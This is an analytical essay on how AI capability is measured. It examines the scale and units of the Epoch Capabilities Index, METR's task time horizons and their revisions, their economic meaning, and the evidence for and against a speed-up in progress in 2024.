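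The zero and the unit of the scale have to be chosen, because the scores don't determine them. The predicted scores stay the same if you add 100 to every capability and difficulty, which preserves the gaps between them, or if you double them all and halve the slopes. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's capability was 1.81 and GPT-5's was 2.65. The public index sets these two models at 130 and 150, so one of the paper's units is about 24 points. Because their values are fixed, neither model has an error range, and every other model's range describes its position relative to them.

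Other models' scores can still change when the anchors are fixed. In an early version of the index, o3 scored 144.3, which put it 5.7 points behind GPT-5. In Epoch AI's data from September 2026, it scored 147.1, only 2.9 points behind. The models had not changed, but Epoch AI had added benchmarks and merged each model's different settings into one entry. o3's early score is also below its later 90% interval of 145.3 to 148.5, so these intervals can understate how much a gap depends on the method.

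### Whether ten points are worth the same everywhere

Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. Epoch AI adds that other things people care about need not change linearly with ECI points.

The claim is true when stated in terms of the odds of success, which are the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones. A score of 75%, for example, means odds of 3. Under the logistic formula, a rise of ten points on the index always multiplies a model's odds on a given benchmark by the same factor. The factor is about 2.2 for WeirdML and about 8.2 for ARC-AGI, whether the model goes from 130 to 140 or from 140 to 150.

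Chess ratings work in the same way. In the Elo system, the chance that player A beats player B, leaving draws aside, is

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(S_B - S_A)/400}}$$

where *S* is a player's rating. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one among beginners and grandmasters alike. Equal gaps therefore have a clear meaning, and it is close to what people mean by being better at chess, since the aim of the game is to win.

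Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability* that even in chess, the odds of winning may not reflect how much better one player is than another. The best chess programs would never lose to a human, however many games they played, but few people would call them infinitely better. These programs draw with each other so often that tournaments start them from unbalanced positions to find out which is stronger. The connection between odds and capability is much looser for benchmarks. A model with eight times another's odds of answering coding questions correctly on a benchmark is not necessarily eight times better at coding.

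A change of scale shows how little the scores say about distance. Take three models at 130, 140 and 150, and replace each capability *C* with

$$C' = e^{C/10}$$

Doing the same to the difficulties and changing the link function to match gives

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + (D'/C')^{10\alpha}}$$

This is the original formula in different symbols, so it predicts the same scores. The new values in the table are divided by *e*¹³ to make them readable, which changes only the unit.

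| ECI | New scale | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 1.0 | 23% | 4% |
| 140 | 2.7 | 39% | 25% |
| 150 | 7.4 | 59% | 72% |

The two gaps are equal on the ECI, but on the new scale they are 1.7 and 4.7, so the second is 2.7 times the first. Replacing *C* with −*e*^(−*C*/10) instead makes the first gap 2.7 times the second. The recent trend of 14 points a year is a straight line on the ECI, roughly fourfold growth a year on the new scale, and a curve that levels off on the third scale. Benchmark results cannot support one scale over another, because all three predict the same scores.

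The exponential scale closely resembles one that people already use, METR's time horizon. When Epoch AI launched the index, 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon. A scale that doubles every 5 points is *e*^(*C*/7.2), and it would be roughly proportional to the time horizon in minutes.

Epoch AI compares the index to an IQ test, and traditional IQ tests share this problem. They rank people by total score and then space the ranks to fit a bell curve, so the spacing comes from the testers' choice of curve. The psychologist Joel Michell has objected to psychological measurement on similar grounds.

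### What could justify the logistic curve

One argument for the ECI's version is simplicity. On its scale, every benchmark's curve has the same shape, apart from being shifted or stretched. On the exponential scale, harder benchmarks have wider curves. If two benchmarks have equal slopes on the ECI scale and difficulties of 130 and 150, the second takes 7.4 times as many exponential units to go from 20% to 80%. A scientist might reasonably adopt the ECI's scale as a convention because it is simpler, but its simplicity doesn't show that its units are equal amounts of ability.

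Even among simple formulas, the logistic curve isn't the only one that fits the scores well. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%. It accounted for 86.8% of the variation in scores, compared with 86.4% for the logistic curve, and the two did about equally well in cross-validation, which tests predictions on scores left out of the fit. But they imply different gaps in capability. Going from 85% to 95% takes the same gain in capability as going from 50% to 60% on the straight line, but about three times as much on the logistic curve.

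The choice between a logistic curve and a straight line matters most for scores near 0% or 100%, where the leading models often are. If the best model scores 2% on a new benchmark and both curves are equally steep in the middle, the logistic curve puts the benchmark's difficulty about twice as far above the model's capability as the straight line does. Ho and colleagues suspect that their difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are too high, because nearly all the scores on those benchmarks lie on the flat part of the curve.

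People's impressions of models don't support the spacing either. In a version of the analysis that included older models, the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was about 0.6 units and the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about 1.0, yet Ho and colleagues acknowledge that many people found the second step less impressive. They suggest that the many notable releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the change feel gradual. They also suggest that the estimate for GPT-3 may be poor because it is based on few scores. Both explanations are plausible, but the evidence so far is against the claim that equal steps are equally impressive to people. If "impressive" instead refers to odds on benchmarks, the claim is true by construction.

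### Benchmarks that follow the models

Lewis also objects that the difficulty of benchmarks depends partly on the progress they are supposed to measure, because designers want tests that separate current models from one another. They abandon tests that every model passes or fails.

Suppose capability starts to grow half as fast, but each new benchmark covers half as wide a range as the last. Models will still go from 20% to 80% on the newest test in about the same time, and a chart of those scores will show no slowdown. Item response theory is meant to solve this problem. If enough models take both old and new tests, the program can estimate the new tests' steeper slopes and adjust for them.

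That correction depends on every benchmark having a curve of the same shape. The logistic formula treats a rise from 50% to 73% as the same gain in capability as one from 73% to 88%, whatever the benchmark tests. Lewis sees no reason to expect this to hold for every benchmark, and the current list ranges from chess puzzles to story writing and long office tasks. If the shape changes gradually as benchmarks get harder, a slowdown can look like steady progress, or steady progress can look like an acceleration.

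A change in the mix of subjects can also alter the size of a gap. For example, suppose an index averages test scores, and model A scores 60 on knowledge and 40 on coding, while model B scores 62 and 60. With three knowledge tests and one coding test, the averages are 55 and 61.5, a gap of 6.5 points. With one knowledge test and three coding tests, they are 45 and 60.5, a gap of 15.5. Lewis describes this as a rotation of the axis towards whatever the newest models do best. It could explain part of the change in trend in 2024, when reasoning models and new tests of reasoning arrived at about the same time.

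The ECI's results also depend on the mix of benchmarks, even though it is not a plain average. Ho and colleagues note that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, although the questions would be the same. Their data also show the Claude models' strength in coding, while Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench, a test of image understanding. Adding coding tests would therefore raise the scores of Anthropic's models, and adding image tests would raise those of Google's. Since the original paper, the index has added several coding tests, including DeepSWE and FrontierCode.

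Two of the paper's checks limit how serious these worries can be. In the first, the team dropped random sets of benchmarks and refitted the scale 100 times. The median estimate of the leading models' pace was 0.54 units a year, and 95% of the estimates fell between 0.43 and 0.64. So the pace doesn't depend on any one benchmark. But random removal leaves the balance of subjects roughly the same, so this check can't detect a general drift towards coding or reasoning.

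In the second, they compared benchmarks that leading developers report in their announcements with benchmarks that developers don't report. Models looked 0.12 units more capable on the reported benchmarks, which is less than three months of progress at the paper's estimated pace, and the difference was not statistically significant. This is some evidence against widespread tuning of models to particular tests, but it doesn't address Lewis's point that designers tune the tests to the models.

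### A choice between odds and order

Lewis argues that no version of item response theory can provide equal units of ability, and compares two extreme versions to show why.

The first is the Rasch model, which gives every question the same slope. The ratio between two test-takers' odds of answering correctly is then the same on every question. If Ana's odds are three times Ben's, she has a 75% chance on a question where Ben has 50%, and a 25% chance on one where he has 10%. Replacing all the questions wouldn't change that ratio, but it could change the gap between their exam marks. Equal distances on a Rasch scale therefore always represent the same ratio of odds, as they do in chess ratings.

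This works only if the benchmarks have the same slope. Their slopes differ a great deal, as WeirdML and ARC-AGI show, so Epoch AI would have to discard many of them or build new ones that match. Even then, the scale would measure how likely a model is to answer questions correctly. Raising the odds of a correct answer from 1 to 3 might not take the same improvement in maths as raising them from 3 to 9.

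Mokken scaling, at the other extreme, assumes only that greater ability never lowers the chance of success on any question, so each question's curve can have any shape as long as it does not fall. This assumption is plausible for a much wider range of tests, but the method only ranks the test-takers. Any stretching of the scale that preserves their order fits equally well, including the exponential one above, so the method cannot show whether progress is speeding up.

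The ECI lies between the two and, in Lewis's view, has the drawbacks of both. Because slopes vary, a ten-point gap doesn't always mean the same difference in odds. The scale is also built from right answers, so it doesn't directly measure the ability behind them. Adding more axes would not help with this. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) still passes a weighted sum of each model's abilities through an S-shaped curve, so the spacing on each axis still depends on the curve.

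Lewis's argument matters less to a company that wants to know how often a model will complete a certain kind of task, because odds describe success rates directly if the benchmark resembles the company's work. The argument is much more damaging to claims about capability in general, such as that AI improved twice as much this year as last. The FAQ makes this kind of claim when it treats changes in the ECI's slope as signs of faster or slower progress.

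### What the index gets right

Ho and colleagues say that capability is "of course" not one number, but that they wanted to see how far the simplest version, a single number, would go. Epoch AI now also publishes separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with a general score of 155 can have the mathematics results expected of a model at 160.

On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, this simple formula accounted for an average of 81% of the variation between models. Ho and colleagues also used the capability scores to predict time horizons. They fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon for about 60% of the models that METR had measured, then tested it on the rest, where it accounted for 85% of the variation. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, accounted for 75% by itself, and the median for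 the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 62%. FrontierMath accounted for 97%, more than the index, but only about ten models had both a FrontierMath score and a measured time horizon.

This was good evidence that the index measures something broader than performance on its own benchmarks. Repeating the test today would be less informative because Epoch AI has since added METR's time horizons to the index's inputs.

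However, accurate predictions do not establish that equal gaps in ECI points are equal gaps in capability. An analyst could replace every capability score with its exponential and adjust the formulas to match without changing any prediction. The straight-line relation with time horizons shows that ECI points are spaced roughly like doublings of the time horizon, but also that exponentiated ECI points are spaced roughly like minutes. It therefore gives no reason to prefer either pair of scales.

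Lewis concedes that the general rise in ECI hardly depends on using a logistic curve as the link function. Models' ranks correlate with their ECI scores at about 0.97, and a chart of progress over time looks much the same with either measure.

But two scales can correlate that highly and still put very different distances between scores. The three values on the exponential scale (1.0, 2.7 and 7.4) also correlate at 0.97 with the evenly spaced values 130, 140 and 150, even though the second gap on the exponential scale is 2.7 times the first.

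Some comparisons of gaps hold on any scale that keeps the models in the same order. The gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 is larger than the gap between o3 and GPT-5, because o3 lies between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Other comparisons hold only if the scale isn't stretched too much. The gap between GPT-4 and o3 is about seven times as large as the gap between o3 and Claude Opus 4.5 on the ECI, and 2.6 times as large on the exponential scale, so it is larger on both scales but the ratio changes.

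Even the order of the leading models is often uncertain. In the September 2026 data, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol all score between 161.1 and 162.5, and the 90% interval for each is about 6 points wide.

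## Task time horizons as a measure of capability

METR's time horizon is measured in units of time, which, unlike ECI points, have a meaning outside the tests. Ten ECI points mean little until someone converts them into odds on a benchmark, but everyone knows how long an hour is. Time also has a true zero, so one task can be four times as long as another, though an AI model that can do the longer task is not necessarily four times as capable.

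### From timed tasks to a horizon

METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do the tasks. They have about five years of relevant experience on average and, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), earn $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses, including one for whoever finishes a task fastest. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. For two attempts this is the square root of the product of their times, so one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. Fithian notes that METR had no usable human times for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate.

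The suite that METR used until November 2026 had 228 tasks. Of these, 66 are tiny software actions that take people seconds or minutes, 157 come from a collection called HCAST, and 5 are long machine-learning research problems from a set called RE-Bench. METR runs each model on each task several times, usually six to eight, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the curve that it then fits for each model:

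$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here *t* is the task's length in human time, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and *β* sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is one hour and *β* is 1, the model succeeds on 80% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is therefore 15 minutes. Real curves can be much shallower, as with Claude Opus 4.6, which has a 50% horizon of 12 hours but an 80% horizon of a little over one hour.

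The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works on them. When models succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people. A model's chance of success can also vary widely between tasks that are all as long as its 50% horizon. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again would not help with the tasks it always failed.

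### The trend and its revisions

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. If the trend continued for another two to four years, METR said, AI agents would be able to do many tasks that take people a week.

In January 2026 METR enlarged its task suite and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of its 33 models. Most of the new estimates fell within the old error ranges. The doubling time over the whole period stayed at 196 days, although it was shorter for models since 2023. Two months later METR removed a penalty term that had made the fitted curves too shallow, which lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The estimate for Opus 4.5 fell from 320 minutes to 293, and the estimate for Opus 4.6 is now 719 minutes.

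Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that in the November 2026 update, GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons are still doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The update came 20 months after METR's forecast, which puts this result a little earlier than the early end of the forecast range.

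Individual horizons near the top of a suite are very uncertain. METR's March 2026 analysis shows how far reasonable changes would move the estimate for Opus 4.6, which was then the leading model:

| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| None | 12 hours |
| Treat no task as longer than 8 hours | 10 to 11 hours |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
| Correct for noise in the human times | about 8 hours, but anywhere from 5 to 12 |
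| Leave out tasks that are public | 7 hours |

Oddly, better performance lowers the horizon in the third row. The curve has a fixed shape, so a few failures on very easy tasks make it slope more gently and cross 50% at a longer task length. The effect in the last row, nearly five hours of the horizon, comes almost entirely from the handful of RE-Bench problems, on which Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.

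The human times are noisy too. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. Counting only successful attempts makes tasks look shorter than they are, because the people who would take longest often give up. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%.

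The growth rate is much more reliable than the horizons themselves, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount doesn't change the doubling time. It changed by less than 10% in all of ErnestScribbler's variations. *WeirdML Time Horizons* estimated horizons on another set of tasks and found a doubling time of 4.8 months, close to METR's, but much longer horizons (38 hours for Opus 4.6 and 14.5 hours for GPT-5). The rate could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, because the long tasks would then look too short compared with the easy ones. ErnestScribbler had no data to check this.

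### Ord's half-life model

The 50% line is a convention, and few employers would accept a worker who fails half the time. How far the horizon shrinks at higher reliability depends on why longer tasks fail more often. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple answer, in which an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute that a person would need for the task. Success then falls exponentially with length:

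$$P(\text{success}) = 2^{-t/h}$$

The horizon *h* is a half-life, as in radioactive decay. An agent with a half-life of 12 hours completes half of its 12-hour tasks, a quarter of its 24-hour tasks and an eighth of its 36-hour tasks. Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, an essay version of the paper, gives one rationale: a task is a series of steps, and failing any of them can end the attempt.

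In this model, an agent's 99% horizon is only 1/69 of its 50% horizon, or about ten minutes for the agent in the example. Going from 50% to 99% reliability on tasks of the same length takes 6.1 doublings of the horizon, which is a little over two years at one doubling every 131 days.

Ord's formula fitted METR's early data well, but Hamilton later found that a curve with one more parameter fitted better. In this curve, called a Weibull curve, the exponent *t/h* becomes (*t/h*)^*κ*. When *κ* is below 1, the failure rate appears to fall as tasks get longer. Hamilton's values were between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for people. The table compares the two curves for a 12-hour horizon, using 0.7 for *κ*:

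| | Constant failure rate | Weibull curve, *κ* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon | 3.9 hours | 2.4 hours |
| 90% horizon | 1.8 hours | 49 minutes |
| 99% horizon | 10 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Success on a 24-hour task | 25% | 32% |

Ord accepted the correction in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. So agents do better on very long tasks than the half-life model implies, and worse on short ones. Estimates of how much worse vary. *BRIDGE* (2026), which infers human times from the models' own results, puts the leading models' 80% horizon at about a third of their 50% horizon, as a constant failure rate would give. For Opus 4.6 on METR's tasks, the ratio is closer to a tenth, though METR finds that fitting other reasonable curves can double the 80% horizon.

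*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao 2026) proves that success rates at different task lengths can't show that an agent's failure rate falls as it works through a task, so the Weibull result doesn't establish this. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and 16 hours on the other half. It would complete 45% of four-hour tasks and 36% of eight-hour tasks. A single constant failure rate that gave 45% success at four hours would give only 20% at eight, so the failure rate seems to be falling, although it is constant within each kind of task. GPT-5 always solved some tasks and never solved others, which suggests that such differences between tasks are large.

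Zhao also tested whether a long task is just a short one with more steps. In four experiments on two open models, asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the first steps, which were the same in both versions. The tasks were artificial, and much of the effect came from the longer lists in the prompt. But if the same holds for real work, success on short tasks does not reliably predict success on long ones, whichever curve a forecaster uses.

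### Whether exponential horizons mean exponential capability

Lewis, whose objections to the ECI's units are discussed above, objects similarly to minutes as a unit. On METR's suite, the logarithm of a model's horizon rises almost linearly with the raw share of tasks it solves, and each doubling of the horizon corresponds to about 6 percentage points. *How to game the METR plot* likewise finds that accuracy on the HCAST tasks alone is enough to predict the trend.

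The reason is how METR spaced the tasks, which run from about one second to somewhat over 20 hours, a range of about 16 doublings. If the tasks are spread evenly over those doublings, each doubling of the time horizon covers about another 6% of them. A doubling every 131 days therefore adds about 17 percentage points a year to the test score, so the same results plotted as a score would look like steady improvement.

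The exponential trend is still real, because METR measured the human times separately and its method doesn't force horizons to double at regular intervals. If horizons had grown by an hour a year, the share of tasks solved would have risen more and more slowly. The share solved is no better as a scale, because it depends on which tasks are in the suite. If the tasks had lasted one hour, two hours, three hours and so on, the share solved would have risen roughly in proportion to the horizon, so it would have looked exponential too.

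Lewis's second argument is about people. The time a person needs for a task may itself grow exponentially with its difficulty:

$$\text{time} \propto 10^{\,\text{difficulty} - \text{ability}}$$

An adult who knows the multiplication tables answers a question from them much faster than a child who has to work it out, but might need weeks with the textbooks to solve an exam problem that a doctoral student in mathematics finishes in an hour. If each step up in difficulty multiplies the time people need, a model that climbs the scale of difficulty at a constant speed will have an exponentially growing time horizon, and the exponential will come from how human completion times grow with difficulty. Psychologists do find that completion times tend to vary by multiples, and METR's contractors show the same pattern. METR's own engineers were also about ten times faster than the contractors at tasks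 taken from maintaining METR's code, so "a two-hour task" means one that takes a particular kind of person two hours.

The weak point is the lack of a separate scale for difficulty. If difficulty is defined as the logarithm of human time, the formula is true by definition and gives no information about AI. Fithian's measure is more independent because it estimates difficulty from the models' successes and failures. Apart from a flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, this difficulty rises roughly in line with the logarithm of human time. The models' estimated abilities, once rescaled, are also almost identical to METR's horizons on a logarithmic axis. That is good evidence that the logarithm of the horizon behaves like the ability in an item response model. But the scale of ability again comes from the logistic curve, so it is still unclear what makes that curve's units equal.

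Lewis also argues against treating minutes as capability by citing the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6. The time horizon rose from 293 to 719 minutes, and this gain of 426 minutes is larger than the entire gain from the first computers to Opus 4.5. In doublings, the step is only 1.3, compared with 6.4 from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5.

The example depends on a noisy estimate. With the private tasks alone, Opus 4.6's horizon is 431 minutes, and the step is just under half as large as all earlier progress. At 80% reliability, Lewis says, it is about 40% as large. But the problem returns with every doubling, because the latest doubling of any quantity adds as much as all the growth before it. The same is true of the number of transistors on a chip, and nobody finds that absurd, because transistors can be counted. The example therefore shows only that measuring capability in minutes conflicts with what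 people ordinarily mean by the word. Lewis allows that the intuition could be wrong, since people perceive brightness and loudness on a roughly logarithmic scale.

The relation between horizons and the ECI points the same way. Ho and colleagues, whose capability score accounted for 85% of the variation in log horizons (R² = 0.85), also give a formula for converting a score *C* on their original scale into minutes:

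$$\text{horizon} = e^{\,3.69\,C - 4.58}$$

| Model | Capability score | Horizon from the formula (minutes) | METR's January 2026 estimate (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | 37 | 60 |
| o3 | 2.51 | 108 | 121 |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 | 214 |

The leading models' scores rose by about 0.55 a year. The formula converts this linear rise into time horizons that grow by a factor of *e*^(3.69 × 0.55), or 7.6, a year, doubling about every four months. The ECI's straight line and METR's exponential therefore represent much the same data. Because the two groups used mostly different tests, their agreement supports the order of the models and the pace of change, but it doesn't favour a straight line over an exponential or the reverse.

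### Longer tasks and economic value

The best argument for measuring progress directly in minutes is economic. Employers pay for labour by the hour. If a contractor charges $100 an hour, a model that completes an eight-hour task saves $800, while one that completes a one-hour task saves $100. On this view, the horizon measures the value of the largest job a customer can give a model, and if the horizon grows exponentially, so does that value, whether or not intelligence grows at the same rate.

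A model's value also depends on how many tasks it can do. METR points out that solving a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems is a one-hour task done a thousand times. A model with a one-hour horizon could therefore do a thousand hours of paid work if enough such problems existed. Cotra expects a model's value to depend even less on its horizon when horizons are long, because projects that take a person months usually split into pieces. If they split cleanly, agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could keep making progress on projects of any size, and a longer horizon would add little. Cotra doubts that projects will split this cleanly, because people working on a project benefit from understanding the whole of it.

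METR warns against reading an eight-hour horizon as the ability to do a day's work. Its tasks are self-contained and have a clear result that a program can check. Most jobs involve other people, unclear goals and knowledge that an employee has built up over months, so METR compares its human times to those of a new hire or a freelancer. Models do worse on messier tasks, and their results drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. In some fields, human time may not be a useful guide to AI success. Fithian cites METR's work on video understanding and a study by Mertens and colleagues of a broad range of work tasks, both of which found only a weak relation between the two.

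Measured productivity has risen far less than time horizons. Lewis notes that horizons went from about one hour to about five in 2025 and early 2026, while METR's heavily caveated estimates of AI's effect on software engineers' productivity went from a 20% loss to a 20% gain.

More recent evidence is stronger. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people either Opus 4.6 or the later Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to speed up a program that trains a model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Fable 5 is 6 or 7 points above Opus 4.6 on the ECI. At the usual rate of about 5 points per doubling of the time horizon, its horizon would be two to three times as long, so productivity probably rose somewhat less than the horizon did. The study was a pilot with a single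 task, and improving a measurable speed is the sort of work models do best.

AI may be doubling the speed of AI research at Anthropic, according to Newsroom America's account of a METR study. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) cautions that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the figure. Results were less favourable when Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real, ordinary office tasks from Epoch AI's staff. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

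## Whether progress sped up in 2024

The ECI and METR's time horizons both climbed faster after 2024 than before. Forecasters pay close attention to this because a trend that has steepened once may steepen again. But a speed-up is hard to establish from a capability curve, because comparing the size of earlier and later gains requires units that mean the same thing along the whole axis.

### A trend line with one break

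Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* covers 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, 17 of which set a new record on the index. The analysts fitted one straight line to those records, then two lines that meet at a break. They tried 5,000 dates for the break and kept the date that gave the smallest errors.

The best-fitting break was on 8 April 2024. The index rose by 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 points a year after it. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the analysts used two standard criteria that penalise extra parameters. Both favoured the break, by factors of about 13 and 6. The size and date of the change are much less certain. The 90% interval is 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date. The same method found a 40% speed-up in METR's time horizons in October 2024.

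A single break is a crude way to model an acceleration, and Epoch AI acknowledges that real accelerations may be more gradual. In April 2026 it therefore compared eight curves, ranging from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date. It fitted each curve to the models released up to a given point, checked the curve's predictions for the next six months, then added another model and repeated the process.

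Two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best predictions on three of four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon, and an index that the analysts built from answers to individual mathematics problems. The reasoning line started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several steadily accelerating curves also did well, so the exact shape is uncertain. The result held when the analysts filled the gaps between records with straight lines, so it did not depend on how often companies released models. On the fourth measure, an index built from WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best.

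### The case for a real change

OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Around the same time, developers began using more reinforcement learning and more computation per answer. Epoch AI thinks these changes drove the acceleration. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, and the three measures that sped up consist largely of programming and mathematics. WeirdML allows a model only five attempts at submitting working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not focused on in training. If this explanation is right, progress on work that is hard to check may not have sped up.

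The break in the ECI comes five months before the first reasoning models, and its 90% interval also ends before they arrived. The method may explain some of this gap. The two fitted lines have to meet, so they can't show a sudden jump in September, and the best fit steepens earlier instead. The data also listed Gemini 1.5 Pro with a score of 132.3 and a release date of May 2024. Epoch AI's September 2026 data splits that model into a May version at 127.2 and a September version at 132.7. With only 17 records, moving one by four months could shift the break noticeably.

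But the same data show that models without reasoning sped up too. Their record rose by only 1.4 points in the 13 months from GPT-4 to April 2024, then by 10 points in the next 11 months. The later pace is about 11 points a year, not far below the 14 points a year for reasoning models. The trend of 6 points a year for non-reasoning models is an average of a nearly flat year and a fast one.

Reasoning is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. GPT-4 may have been ahead of the trend, in which case the trend caught up during the flat year. GPT-4's score may also have been too high, since it is uncertain by about 5 points either way.

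### The case for a change in the tests

Lewis suggests instead that the new tests from 2024 tilted the index towards the strengths of reasoning models. The newer benchmarks also separate models more sharply, with slopes on average about 1.5 times as steep as those of pre-2024 benchmarks.

The fit is meant to adjust for steeper slopes, but if it underestimates them, it overstates the gains in capability. Lewis found that the ratio rises from 1.5 to about 2 without the penalty that the fitting program applied to extreme values. If 2 is the true figure, a program that used 1.5 would overstate gains on the new tests by a third, making a steady 8.3 points a year appear to rise to 11.1. That difference of 2.8 points is a little under 40% of the rise that Epoch AI measured. The rest would have to come from the tilt, from benchmarks whose curves have different shapes, or from real progress.

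Lewis's explanation for the time horizons is similar. METR's suite combines very short software actions with much longer tasks. If the long tasks are chains of small steps, small differences in reliability have a larger effect on them. Models that improved at a constant rate would then seem to speed up as they moved from the short tasks to the long ones. Lewis finds a bend at about the right place, where models solve roughly a quarter of the tasks. If Lewis is right, the ECI and the time horizons share a distortion, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

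The timing also weakens Lewis's explanation, though it doesn't refute it. In the METR data that Epoch AI used, GPT-4 already solved 36% of the tasks in March 2023 and had a horizon of five minutes, longer than most of the tiny actions take. But the break in the horizons came 19 months later. METR's suite had fewer long tasks at that stage, which would put the join somewhat above a quarter, closer to GPT-4's score.

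### Predictions that could separate the explanations

| Test | If progress really sped up | If the tests caused the bend | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refit the ECI with only benchmarks from before 2024 | The bend remains | The bend shrinks or disappears | Epoch AI's two analyses don't include this |
| Follow one unchanged benchmark | It bends, if developers trained for that kind of task | It stays straight | WeirdML stays straight |
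| Compare measures whose slopes changed by different amounts | No particular pattern | A larger change in slope brings a larger bend | Lewis sees this pattern in three measures |
| Fit METR's long tasks alone | The trend bends in 2024 | The trend is straight | The trend is steeper than for the whole suite, but this doesn't show whether it bends |

WeirdML comes closest to a decisive test, but both sides can explain its result. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a bend in the trend would be hard to detect. Lewis found the pattern by comparing three measures by eye, and admits that this may have been a case of seeing what would suit the theory. Refitting the ECI with old benchmarks would be more informative, though leading models now score close to the maximum on many of them.

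The same model can look like an acceleration or not, depending on which benchmarks are used. Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd reports that outside estimates put Anthropic's Mythos model on trend on Epoch AI's index. On Anthropic's version, the same model represented about six months of progress in two. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agentic tasks, while scores at the top of Epoch AI's index depend more on mathematics.

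Progress in mathematics and programming probably sped up somewhat, because reasoning models brought new training methods aimed at those subjects. The factor of 1.85 is much less certain.

### The index in late 2026

In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the record score among reasoning models was rising by 14 points a year, and projected that trend forward. The projection for 9 November, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, was 167.9, with a 90% interval from 164.4 to 173.9. Globaia, a site that charts Epoch AI's data, puts the record at 174, and Hong lists Fable 5.2 as one of the two models at the top of the index. A score of 174 is at the upper edge of the interval and about five months ahead of the trend.

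This could be the start of another acceleration, but it is a single result, and the index had just changed. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) dates the switch to a Bayesian method to 4 November, five days before the release. The September line comes from the older version. The two versions agree by design at 130 and 150 but can differ everywhere else.

Globaia's scores may differ a lot from the September data at the lower end. Globaia puts GPT-4 at 122, whereas the September data had it at 126. On the September figures, the record rose by 3 points a year from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then by 17.7 points a year from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5, nearly six times as fast. Changing only GPT-4's score to 122 raises the first pace to 6.3 points a year, which makes the second less than three times as fast. However, the September data also included a later version of GPT-4 at 122, so Globaia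 may be showing that one.

### How earlier forecasts have done

In the autumn of 2025, Ho and colleagues extrapolated their original scale and forecast that the leading models would improve by 0.55 units a year, reaching about 4.4 units by October 2028. One of their units equals 23.8 points on the public index, so the forecast pace is 13.1 points a year (95% interval 10.7 to 16.0). The 2028 forecast corresponds to about 192 points on that index.

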